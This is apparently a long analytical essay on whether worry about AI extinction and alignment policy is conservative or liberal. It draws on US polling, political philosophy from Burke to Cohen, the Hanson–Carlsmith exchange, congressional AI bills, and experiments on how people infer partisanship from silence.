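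Annenberg's survey is recent, so its date can't explain the small gap. With about 640 Democrats and 515 Republicans, a 5-point difference could easily be chance, but it is close to the 7 points Pew found the same summer. In Annenberg's previous wave, in February and March, Democrats were more negative by 7 points. That adds less support than a new sample would, because nearly all the summer respondents had also taken part in the earlier wave.

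Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew includes people who only lean towards a party. Quinnipiac and Ipsos report independents separately, which leaves firmer partisans in each party, and their views tend to be further apart. POLITICO sorted people by their 2024 vote, so anyone who had since turned against Trump still counted as a Trump voter. These choices alone could account for a difference of several points.

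### Fearing AI, disliking it and distrusting its makers

Headlines about "AI scepticism" often mix three attitudes that a person can hold separately: believing that AI may cause a catastrophe, disliking AI in general, and distrusting the companies that build it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, believes that AI may cause a catastrophe but does not dislike AI in general.

Many ordinary Americans have similar mixed feelings. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 38 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat excited about AI and 78 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 116 percent, so at least 16 percent of Republicans were both. By the same calculation, at least 20 percent of Democrats were both.

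In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters around the beginning of March 2026, 26 percent viewed AI favourably and 46 percent negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Of the public figures, institutions and other subjects in the survey, only Iran had a lower favourable share. Among people aged 18 to 34, unfavourable views exceeded favourable ones by more than 40 points, while men over 50 were slightly favourable on balance.

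Democrats also like AI less than Republicans do. *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (Fox News, 2026) reports an April poll in which 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI and 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. In the ABC poll that October, 63 percent of Democrats said AI was bad for society, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. The parties were also 16 points apart on extinction in that poll, but only 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of it. At least 23 percent of Democrats therefore thought AI was bad for society without seeing a high risk that it would kill everyone. Counting all Democrats who think AI is bad for society as worried about catastrophe would overstate how many agree with the alignment community.

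Democrats now trust AI companies less than Republicans do, though the parties hardly differed in 2024. That year, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By February 2026, when Pew surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the shares were 53 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI swung even further. Republicans were the more doubtful party by 16 points under Biden, and Democrats were by 13 under Trump. Answers about trust can evidently depend on who is in power, even when the technology is the same.

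Trust also varies by company. Axios and the polling firm Harris rank the 100 most visible US brands by reputation every year. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, and the company ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

Anthropic's score doesn't necessarily show what respondents think about AI catastrophe. The company warns about catastrophe more than its rivals do, but it had also quarrelled with the Trump administration by refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A respondent could admire it for that, or like its products, without having any opinion about extinction. The scores measure reputation and aren't percentages, so they can't be compared with the polls on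 extinction.

People who distrust AI companies may still think the companies mean their warnings. In POLITICO's September poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed that the technology could destroy humanity, while 26 percent thought such statements were a marketing strategy, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Critics of the alignment community often describe the warnings as marketing.

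### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

Most voters who expect AI to cause a catastrophe don't rank it among their top concerns. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't include AI in their top two.

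Subtracting that quarter from the 27 percent leaves only about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. The figures are rounded, so the real share could be from about 4 to 11 percent, but it isn't far from the 6 percent of all voters who named AI. Voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem scarcely more likely than voters overall to rank it as a top issue. By the same arithmetic, around two-thirds of the voters who made AI a priority didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably had other worries, such as jobs or data centres.

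A second survey found even less interest. In a July 2026 poll of voters that Puck (2026) published, 2 percent named AI as the most important issue facing the country and another 2 percent put it second. The combined 4 percent was half the figure for crime and below the 6 percent for the environment, but above the 2 percent for abortion. Both polls came before AI executives publicly called for a slowdown in September, so the shares may have risen since.

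Members of the alignment community therefore differ from the public much more in their priorities than in their beliefs. More than a quarter of American voters hold a version of the belief that AI might kill everyone, although outsiders sometimes treat it as specific to a small Californian subculture. Nearly all of these voters vote based on other issues.

Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, AI could quickly become a priority after a disaster, and its low ranking today would be a poor guide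 to how people would vote then.

Respondents may also not hold these beliefs deeply. Someone who had never thought about extinction before a pollster asked can quickly answer "likely", but has little reason to change their politics as a result. A voter who really expected AI to end humanity would normally rank it above taxes, unless they thought nobody could do anything about it.

The Associated Press spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, for its report on the AP-NORC poll. He worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots turn on people, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

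## Are the ideas and policies of AI alignment conservative or liberal in themselves?

The case for caution about AI is conservative by temperament, since the goal is to protect what people have from a change they may be unable to undo. But many alignment researchers hope for a radically different future. Some want to end ageing and death, and some expect humanity to become something else entirely. Their policies don't belong to one side either, because most resemble older causes of both the left and the right.

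### Protecting what already exists

Edmund Burke, whom many conservatives regard as their founding thinker, set out most of the relevant ideas in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought inherited institutions held more wisdom than one generation's theories, so reformers should be very cautious about abolishing them. He also described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, so the living have no right to ruin what later generations will inherit.

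Both ideas apply easily to AI. A company that builds a system more capable than people, without knowing how to control it, is risking something that also belongs to later generations. The French restored their monarchy after the revolution, but human extinction would be permanent. Burke also wrote that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself, so his principles count against recklessness but not against new machines as such.

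Some American conservatives now make this argument themselves. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, from September 2026, argues that conservatives want to keep their values, institutions and way of life, that they are wary of swift and radical change "whatever its source", and that few developments threaten more such change than AI. This reasoning does not depend on effective altruism.

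The most exact version comes from G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, who defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them (*Rescuing conservatism*, 2011). Bader, reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, identifies three grounds for this bias. The first is that a thing can matter because of its relationship to someone, as a wedding ring does to its wearer. The second is that it can matter as the particular thing it is, as an old oak does even if a nursery could supply a finer one. The third is that people should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to reshape.

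Bader writes the bias as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is. Replacement is justified only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

If a town's old library is worth 10 and gets an extra weight of 3 for already existing, the town should refuse a new library worth 12 but accept one worth 14. Someone who reasons this way could grant that a civilisation of AI systems would be somewhat wiser or happier than humanity and still refuse to let it replace humanity. A strict utilitarian, who favours whatever produces the most good, would have to accept the replacement.

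One problem with the formula is that the replacement gains extra weight of its own once it exists, so people who rightly dreaded the exchange beforehand should be glad of it, or at least indifferent, afterwards. Cohen's bias also covers future things that are certain to exist, so people who think superhuman AI will inevitably replace humanity can't use the bias as a reason to regret it. Bader suggests dropping the extra weight and saying that existing things have a status that others must respect. An objection to extinction holds up better in that form, because it no longer depends on humanity being worth more than its successor.

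A person may not need a conservative outlook to reach Cohen's conclusions. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that someone who judges acts only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and justified attachment*, grounds the bias in people's psychological attachment to the things in their lives and the pain of breaking those attachments. Extinction would break every human attachment at once, and liberals can accept that as a reason to prevent it as readily as conservatives can.

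Duties between generations can also rest on a conservative disposition. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that some of the strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from people's existing attachments and wish to sustain what they value, rather than from a duty to promote the good. A musician who loves a tradition of folk songs, for example, wants people to be around to sing them in 200 years. In an earlier University of Oxford lecture, *Conservatism, Temporal Bias and Future Generations* (2015), Scheffler compares this disposition with Cohen's. Someone who has it could worry about extinction without accepting longtermism.

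Everyday arguments against AI often have a conservative structure too. Goedecke, in *Many anti-AI arguments are conservative arguments*, notes that most of this rhetoric sounds left-wing, although conservatives have historically made arguments of the same kind. He gives four examples:

- Critics accuse AI companies of stealing copyrighted work, but before 2023 much of the left opposed strong intellectual property.
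- They say machine-made art corrodes the human spirit, which resembles the appeals to intuition in arguments against abortion or homosexuality.
- They dismiss strange new art made with technology, as the right has traditionally done.
- They want to halt a technology to save jobs, though many on the left had little sympathy for coal miners who made the same request.

Goedecke, who places himself on the left, attributes the mismatch mainly to timing. Prominent technology executives turned towards Donald Trump in 2024, around the time the public was getting to know chatbots, so people came to associate AI with the right. He adds that many on the left work in the computer jobs that AI threatens.

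Some of Goedecke's comparisons are weaker than others. The labour movement has defended workers against machines that replace them since it began, and Goedecke concedes in a later note that a left focused on labour will naturally oppose AI. None of his examples concerns extinction. They do show that people on one side of politics can support an argument structured like the other side's.

### Is fear of AI only a fear of change?

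Robin Hanson, an economist who has debated Yudkowsky about AI for years, also thinks that worry about alignment is conservative by temperament, and he means it as a criticism. Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, starts by assuming that human culture is very plastic, that over the past 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

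If Hanson is right, people's descendants will soon hold very different values even if nobody builds advanced AI. These descendants might live alongside people born today, and they would be more powerful. They would be unaligned by the standard that alignment researchers apply to machines. Hanson sees only a few differences between them and the feared AI: the AI is made of metal, it takes over implausibly fast, and, because it acts alone, it is less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. He thinks being made of metal can hardly matter much.

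Hanson also worries that voters who see the future clearly might reject it. He says the public saw a nuclear-powered future vividly fifty years ago and in effect voted against it. People might reject AI next, and then whatever comes after it, until progress stops. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023) excerpts a magazine essay in which Hanson attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to "fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance".

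Carlsmith gives the most careful reply to Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He notes that Yudkowsky and others who fear AI most are happy to care about the welfare of AI systems and don't mind that they are made of silicon. He also argues that some differences deserve fear. If your neighbour likes to murder people, you are right to worry when he gains power. So Hanson has to show that AI systems would be no more dangerous than future humans. Carlsmith finds that part of his case weak, because training a system to do useful work in the human economy doesn't guarantee that it will have human values, and laws that protect people now may not bind AI systems that hold most of the physical power.

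Hanson's prediction about human descendants troubles Carlsmith more. Hanson asks whether modern people aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't lock in their descendants' values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that created them, and that even creatures who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad of theirs. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve after thinking it through. Aristotle might, if someone could persuade him that slavery was wrong. But Hanson says reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If so, people have reason to influence later generations' values rather than accept whatever comes. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling future people, and thinks alignment researchers should feel the same unease about controlling AI.

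A comment on Carlsmith's essay defends another part of Hanson's view, that AI systems may not form a united side. Clever people could unite against everyone else, but they don't, because they have little loyalty to one another as clever people. AI systems might have just as little. That would make scenarios in which "the AIs" seize power together less plausible, though many systems competing without regard for people could still do great harm.

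Hanson's account describes the argument for caution better than it describes the people who make it. One reader replied that he and his friends welcome new technologies in general and make an exception for superhuman AI because it could kill everyone. AE Studio's finding that alignment researchers score above the general population on openness also supports this. People who simply feared change would object to much more than AI. Hanson may be right about the wider public, whose worries about AI are less specific.

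### Hopes for transformation and loyalty to everyone

Many people in the alignment community want to protect humanity because of what it could become. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord says that a vision of a vast future, in which people explore much of the cosmos and live far better lives, inspires him to think about present risks. He wants to protect what he calls "this seed of humanity" because he hopes it will develop into something more remarkable. Cohen's attitude is nearly the reverse, since he would protect the existing thing as it is, not as the seed of something that will replace it.

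Some hopes are even more radical. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the different outcomes that people who worry about AI have in mind, describes LessWrong as driven by "the age-old quest to defeat death". It lists missing out on an immortal future in space as one of those outcomes. Someone with that ambition might oppose a reckless AI company because a catastrophe would end their chance of achieving it.

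Cohen's philosophy fits badly with such hopes. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) developed his remarks into a new challenge to human enhancement technologies. If people should accept some things as given, the human lifespan is an obvious candidate. An alignment researcher who uses Cohen to argue against replacing humans with machines therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't forbid a pill that lets people live for 500 years.

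The community also differs from conservatives on loyalty. In the introduction to an interview, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Wiblin (2017) argues that most of the people whose well-being matters haven't been born, so the welfare of future generations should be "our number one moral concern". This view gives no priority to one's own country or family. Burke thought public affection begins with the "little platoon" a person is born into and spreads to country and mankind. He also complained that an age of "sophisters, economists, and calculators" had replaced the age of chivalry, and his followers could easily see effective altruists as calculators.

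The disagreement about loyalty doesn't affect the goal of avoiding extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy every nation and family too. But the disagreement matters a great deal when choosing policies. A universalist could accept a slowdown that made the United States lose its lead over China if it lowered the risk to humanity, while a nationalist would ask what China would do with the lead.

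### Conservatives who work on alignment

In 2025 two alignment researchers with conservative beliefs and lifestyles argued that standard accounts of alignment contain liberal assumptions. They define liberals as people who treat a social barrier as suspect until someone justifies it, and conservatives as people who treat it as legitimate until someone shows it does harm.

The two researchers criticized Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought for longer and had grown up more closely together. They also criticized *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about a world that has solved scarcity and most of its other problems. They thought both visions relied on people's values converging and treated conflict as a fault to repair.

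They drew instead on theorists of "agonistic" democracy, who hold that conflict between values is permanent and that institutions should contain it rather than remove it. Their main example was family life. A child who asks to stay up late can lose the argument a hundred times, but winning it once sets a precedent. Once most ten-year-olds have smartphones, a parent who refuses looks cruel. Parents who want to keep a rule can therefore only defend it. An AI that adapted the world to everyone's wishes would resemble a parent who never says no, and people would lose the limits that give loyalty, discipline and achievement their meaning.

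In a second essay, the researchers proposed giving AI systems duties and limits instead of goals to maximise. They wanted veto points, rules that expire unless renewed, and ways to recover from mistakes. They would also forbid releasing any system that couldn't be withdrawn afterwards, a rule that applies Burke's caution to engineering.

LessWrong users raised several objections:

- Economic competition would destroy old norms whatever philosophers preferred, because communities that refused powerful AI would lose their resources to those that used it. An authority strong enough to protect traditional communities forever would be a kind of machine god, which few conservatives want.
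- Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require agreement. His AI would act only where people's considered wishes cohere. Whether those wishes would be liberal is a prediction, and longer reflection might make people more conservative.
- People put up with disagreement partly because nobody can thrive without other people. An AI that needed nobody would lack this reason for restraint, so its values would have to be much closer to human ones.
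- Liberal rules suit abundance and conservative rules suit scarcity, and AI should produce abundance.

The researchers replied that material abundance wouldn't end conflict, because people also want things that remain scarce. They denied claiming that existing norms could survive superhuman AI. They were asking which future humanity should want, and said they had no complete plan for reaching it.

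The objections weaken the remedy more than the diagnosis. Yudkowsky's proposal may allow for a conservative outcome, but the researchers have a point that many of its supporters expect disagreement to fade. With so few conservatives in the field, that expectation could easily go unchallenged. The third objection is the most serious because it suggests that human institutions limit conflict only when the parties need one another.

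Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks right-wing politics is the best equipped to deal with advanced AI, and he offers three ideas from it.

The first is to stop assuming that people are roughly equal in ability. Ngo borrows this from an argument about existing human groups, which one critic dismissed as bogus science. He applies it to the much larger gaps he expects between ordinary people, people who use AI well, and AI systems. Societies will need rules that work despite those gaps.

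Ngo's second idea is protectionism. A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one gets richer, but may lose control of its affairs. He thinks the whole human economy will soon be in the same position relative to companies run by AI. If so, governments shouldn't let those companies operate from lightly regulated havens while they gain influence elsewhere.

Ngo's third idea is national conservatism, the view that a government should look after a particular group of people. A fully automated country could grow rich and powerful without benefiting any of its citizens, and he thinks people whose politics centre on citizens would notice this sooner than people whose politics centre on growth.

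Some of Ngo's critics defended liberalism as the only framework that lets people with different values live together stably. His supporters answered that liberalism relies on people being useful to one another, which advanced AI could end. Another critic said that real right-wing governments cut taxes and side with big business, whereas a society coping with AI would need redistribution. Some pointed out that protectionism hadn't saved Qing China from smaller industrial powers, and others feared what a nationalist America would do to everyone else if it had the only superhuman AI.

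Ngo's second idea also shows how loosely some of these labels fit. Trade unions and much of the American left have supported protectionism for decades, and free trade was long the orthodox Republican position. He could have made the same argument about AI companies to a union audience.

### Which side do the policies resemble?

The policies are easier to place on the political spectrum than the philosophy, because each has precedents. The table covers the main proposals in the United States. Most would restrain AI developers, but a federal override of state laws would usually loosen those restraints. The names of some backers come from a September 2026 survey of the debate in the Hindustan Times.

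| Policy | Older preference on the left | Older preference on the right | Who has backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of the most powerful models | Government approval of new medicines | Few precedents, apart from populist distrust of large companies | Sam Altman of OpenAI, in 2023; Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), also in 2023 |
| Liability for harm | Consumer lawsuits against tobacco and drug companies | Libertarian preference for courts over regulators | Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin (Democrat), in a 2025 bill |
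| Independent audits | Outside checks on corporations | Private inspectors in place of a state agency | Sponsors of a House bill; Anthropic, for its own laboratory |
| A pause | Environmental precaution; the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s | Religious conservatives' opposition to human cloning | Bernie Sanders; Vice-President J.D. Vance has said firms should stop voluntarily |
| Treaties | Trust in international institutions | Ronald Reagan's arms control with the Soviet Union | Sanders, who wants one with China |
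| Chip export controls | Limits on trade with repressive governments | Hostility to China on security grounds | Joe Biden, who imposed broad controls in 2022; Steve Bannon, who wants a complete cutoff |
| Federal override of state laws | National standards, as in civil rights | Lighter regulation of business, against a tradition of states' rights | Donald Trump; Senator Ted Cruz (Republican) |

Licensing leans furthest to the left because it lets a government agency refuse permission in advance, but a Republican, Josh Hawley, helped propose it. By September 2026, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also had what the Hindustan Times called the toughest bill in Congress, which would force developers to submit their models to the government for testing.

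The other bills of that month also involve both parties. Cruz, one of the Republicans most opposed to AI regulation, was negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Observers thought it would let the government ask a court to stop a model's release. A House bill would require outside evaluators and let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below extinction.

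Party leaders were further apart than these bills suggest. Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leaders in Congress, called for urgent action, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted AI companies to police themselves because he thought hasty rules would help China. Democrats were also divided. Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed a project to rebuild the party's ties with the technology industry. The project's main funder has also supported Leading the Future, a political committee that helped weaken AI laws in California and New York.

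Whether a policy appeals to one party or both can depend on its details. Brad Carson, who co-founded a group that uses money from Anthropic to campaign for AI regulation, thinks supporters of a federal law may have to compromise on two issues to win over both parties. One is how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model. The other is whether a bill should cover only extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

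### What local officials thought

The best evidence that people can agree about risks but divide by party over remedies is a survey of local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. More than half were Republicans.

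Party strongly predicted support for regulation. The table gives the share who agreed that the government should regulate AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

The gap fell from 32 to 16 points in a year, though the researchers couldn't rule out chance. Democrats were also more supportive of 13 of the 15 specific policies in the survey. The exceptions were stricter data privacy, which 80 percent of all officials supported, and a ban on facial recognition by the police.

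The party gap varied by policy. Officials answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that Democrats scored about 1.7 points higher than Republicans on a universal basic income and 1.3 points higher on raising corporate taxes. The gap was only about 0.6 points on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The officials disagreed most about welfare and taxes, which had divided their parties long before anyone proposed them as a response to AI.

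Officials' views of the risks from AI differed little by party. Most thought that between 2025 and 2050 AI would increase surveillance (83 percent), spread misinformation (69 percent), make war between great powers more likely (56 percent) and weaken American democracy (53 percent). Hatz and colleagues found no significant party difference on any of these. The only significant difference they found was on physical health and quality of life, about which Republicans were more pessimistic.

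A lack of data can't easily explain this contrast. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers showed each official a random selection of questions. Only about a third of officials answered any given policy question, compared with more than half for the questions about risks, yet the researchers still found large party differences on policy.

The survey dates from 2022 and 2023, and it didn't ask about extinction. Among the public, Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans, so local officials may have divided over the risks too. Converse also found that politicians tend to hold more consistent opinions than voters. But even among the officials surveyed, for whom party matters a great deal, neither side was more likely to expect harm from AI, though those on the left were more likely to want the government to act.

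### Can content fix a policy's side?

A ban on state AI laws would have reduced regulation, so Republicans should have supported it if a policy's content determined whether it was conservative or liberal, and at first many did. In May 2025 the Republican-controlled House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz championed a version of the ban in the Senate.

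On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after withdrawing from a compromise with Cruz. She wanted states to remain free to protect children online and to stop AI from copying musicians' voices, an important issue in Nashville. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected that Washington was overriding the states. The ban put two conservative principles in conflict, light regulation and states' rights, and senators had to decide which mattered more.

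Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban on state AI laws once he had clearly lost, and other supporters of the ban probably did the same. Most of the public argument was about children, artists and the powers of the states, not extinction. The idea still had Republican support after the vote, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

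In Britain, Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when he hosted an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute tests powerful models for risks including loss of human control. Labour kept the institute after taking power in July 2024. In February 2025, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

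In Washington, the parties were reversed. Biden's administration created the American AI Safety Institute, and Trump's renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Within four months of each other, a left-wing government in London and a right-wing one in Washington had both dropped "safety" from the name of an institute their opponents had founded.

In Britain, the Conservatives and Labour both took the danger seriously but still differed over whether to impose binding rules on AI companies, much as the American local officials had. Sunak's institute relied on companies to give it access to their models, and he said he was in no rush to regulate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models.

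## Why can putting one issue first look like a conservative stance?

People who put the risk of extinction first can look conservative because listeners notice what they leave out. American progressives who talk about AI usually bring up inequality, discrimination or corporate power. If a speaker spends an hour on AI and mentions none of these, some listeners will conclude that the speaker doesn't care about them and is therefore on the right.

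In 2022 a machine learning researcher wrote that raising the dangers of advanced AI with colleagues at a large technology company's AI lab was a faux pas, even over lunch. The researcher imagined the colleagues thinking that the speaker must be one of those LessWrong people, who is probably "anti-woke", thinks James Damore shouldn't have lost his job, and puts alarm about AI above the struggles of underprivileged people. (Google had fired Damore, an engineer, in 2017 over a memo about differences between men and women.) The colleagues may have had kinder thoughts, but the researcher expected people to connect worry about AI with support for Damore, even though the worry implies nothing about whom Google should employ.

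### From silence to a label

The inference has four steps:

1. The observer has learned that certain concerns come as a package. In their experience, people who criticise AI companies also talk about biased hiring software and badly paid workers.
2. The observer hears someone stress extinction and say nothing about the rest of the package.
3. The observer takes the silence for indifference or opposition.
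4. The observer picks the label that goes with indifference to inequality, which in the United States is "conservative".

The third step is the weakest. A speaker might leave out inequality because they have only twenty minutes, another panellist is covering it, or they know little about it.

Critics who reason like this can have different complaints. Some think that ranking one problem above another means dismissing the second. If a researcher says that extinction would be worse than biased hiring software, a listener may conclude that the researcher doesn't mind bias. But a doctor who treats a heart attack before a broken wrist still cares about the wrist, and a researcher can likewise care about bias. This misunderstanding is the easiest to clear up, because the researcher can say what they think about bias.

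Other critics argue that attention is fixed, so every grant, front page and congressional hearing about extinction means one fewer about discrimination. They may accept that the researcher deplores discrimination. But because their complaint is about the effects of the researcher's work rather than the researcher's opinions, only evidence about those effects can settle it.

A third group treats neglect of social questions as consent to existing arrangements. They think that anyone who asks how to make AI obey its developers, but never asks who should own those companies, has accepted the present owners. Srinivasan similarly complains that MacAskill sidesteps the causes of inequality. This charge can be made against someone who holds no conservative opinions, since it is that their work helps to preserve what exists.

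The charge is too broad if it applies to anyone who focuses on one issue, since a cancer researcher who never discusses who owns hospitals would then count as conservative. It is stronger against alignment research, because a technique that makes AI systems obey their developers could also give those developers more power over everyone else. An alignment researcher might reply that an AI system nobody can control would be worse, whoever owned it. That is a reason to put control first, but it doesn't settle who should have that control.

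### A worked example

A reasonable inference can produce a false label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people give talks about AI risk, of whom 70 percent are progressive, 5 percent are conservative and 25 percent are neither. A progressive has a 10 percent chance of giving a talk without mentioning inequality, while anyone else has a 60 percent chance.

| | Speakers | Chance of not mentioning inequality | Speakers who don't mention it | Share of the silent speakers |
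|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 700 | 10% | 70 | 28% |
| Conservative | 50 | 60% | 30 | 12% |
| Neither | 250 | 60% | 150 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 250 | 100% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. For each group, multiply its share of all speakers by its chance of silence, then divide by the total for all groups. For progressives this gives

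(0.70 × 0.10) ÷ (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 28%

So when a speaker doesn't mention inequality, the chance that the speaker is progressive falls from 70 to 28 percent, and the chance that the speaker is conservative rises from 5 to 12 percent. An observer who thinks everyone is either progressive or conservative will call the other 72 percent of these speakers conservative, and will be wrong about five out of six of them.

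AE Studio's surveys found even fewer conservatives than this, so suppose that only 2 percent of the speakers are conservative and 28 percent are neither. A speaker who doesn't mention inequality then has a 28 percent chance of being progressive, about a 5 percent chance of being conservative and about a 67 percent chance of being neither. The observer with two categories still calls 72 percent of these speakers conservative, although the number who are has fallen by more than half. The label is now wrong for about fourteen out of fifteen of the people who get it.

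The result also depends on how often progressives leave inequality out. An observer may have learned to expect the topic from the AI ethics community, whose members work on it, but progressives who give technical talks on alignment might leave it out half the time. With the original shares, 66 percent of the speakers who didn't mention inequality would then be progressive and only 6 percent conservative. An observer who kept using the 10 percent figure would be applying a sound rule about one group to another, as Converse's visitor to the Shakers did.

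A conservative listener can make the same inference in the other direction if they expect a sensible person to talk about keeping America ahead of China or about the benefits of free enterprise. Suppose 10 percent of conservatives and 60 percent of everyone else mention neither topic. Among the original 1,000 speakers, that would be 575 people: 420 progressives, 5 conservatives, and 150 who are neither progressive nor conservative. A listener who sorts everyone into left or right would call 99 percent of these speakers left-wing.

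Calling a silent speaker "progressive" would be right about three times in four, much more often than calling them "conservative". Most of that accuracy comes from who works on AI risk, and very little from what the speaker left out, since 70 percent of all the speakers were progressive to begin with, compared with 73 percent of the silent ones.

One listener could therefore call a talk conservative and another call it liberal if it mentions neither inequality nor China. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes a former Biden official who saw something like this happen to effective altruists. The official said people in Silicon Valley view them as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a senator on the left of the Democratic Party, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Silence on other issues can't be the only cause, because both audiences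 also know about the movement's money and policies.

### What experiments on voters show

Political psychologists have tested parts of this inference. It may also explain how people label the alignment community, but that is a hypothesis, because none of the experiments below was about AI.

People guess someone's politics from their priorities alone. For *What Goes with Red and Blue?*, researchers asked Americans to guess the party or ideology of invented candidates. Each candidate had a few biographical details and three ranked issue priorities, which the researchers chose at random. Respondents knew which issues a candidate prioritized, but not what the candidate wanted to do about them.

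The respondents largely agreed with one another. The researchers used half the sample to predict which party each candidate would seem to belong to, and the other half's guesses matched the prediction 64 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. For the most stereotypical candidates, the figure was about 81 percent. Respondents with more political knowledge matched the prediction 68 percent of the time, and those with less matched it 60 percent of the time. An issue was also a stronger signal of party when the candidate ranked it higher, so people who put one issue far above all others may be especially likely to be labeled by it.

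This experiment matches the worked example in two ways. Respondents who guessed a candidate's party had to choose between two, so they couldn't answer "neither". And nearly the same priorities made a candidate seem Republican as made one seem conservative, which suggests that many Americans no longer separate party from ideology. But every candidate had three priorities, so the experiment can't show how people judge someone who has only one.

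Observers also seem to rely too much on opinions. In *Groups, Behaviors, and Issues as Cues of Partisan Attachments in the Public*, Barber and Pope (2022) gave people random biographies and asked them to guess each person's party. The guessers relied more on positions on issues than on group identities or habits, with sexual orientation as a partial exception. For the guessers' own party loyalties, however, opinions mattered far less and group identity predicted more. Someone who hears only a person's view of AI is therefore likely to infer too much about that person's politics.

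*When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires* (Silver and Shaw, 2022) provides the best evidence about silence, reporting eleven experiments with 4,383 participants. In one, 301 people read about a public figure who had to answer a divisive question in front of an audience, such as an elected representative asked at a town hall whether Confederate statues should come down. The public figure always replied that the issue was very complex and that they couldn't take a side. Participants then guessed the person's real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative).

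Participants tended to guess that the speaker's politics were the opposite of the audience's. With a liberal audience, they placed the speaker at 1.11 on average, on the conservative side. With a conservative audience, they placed the speaker at −0.89, on the liberal side. Silver and Shaw argue that observers suspect a speaker who declines to take a side of hiding disagreement, because a speaker who agreed with the audience would have had every reason to say so.

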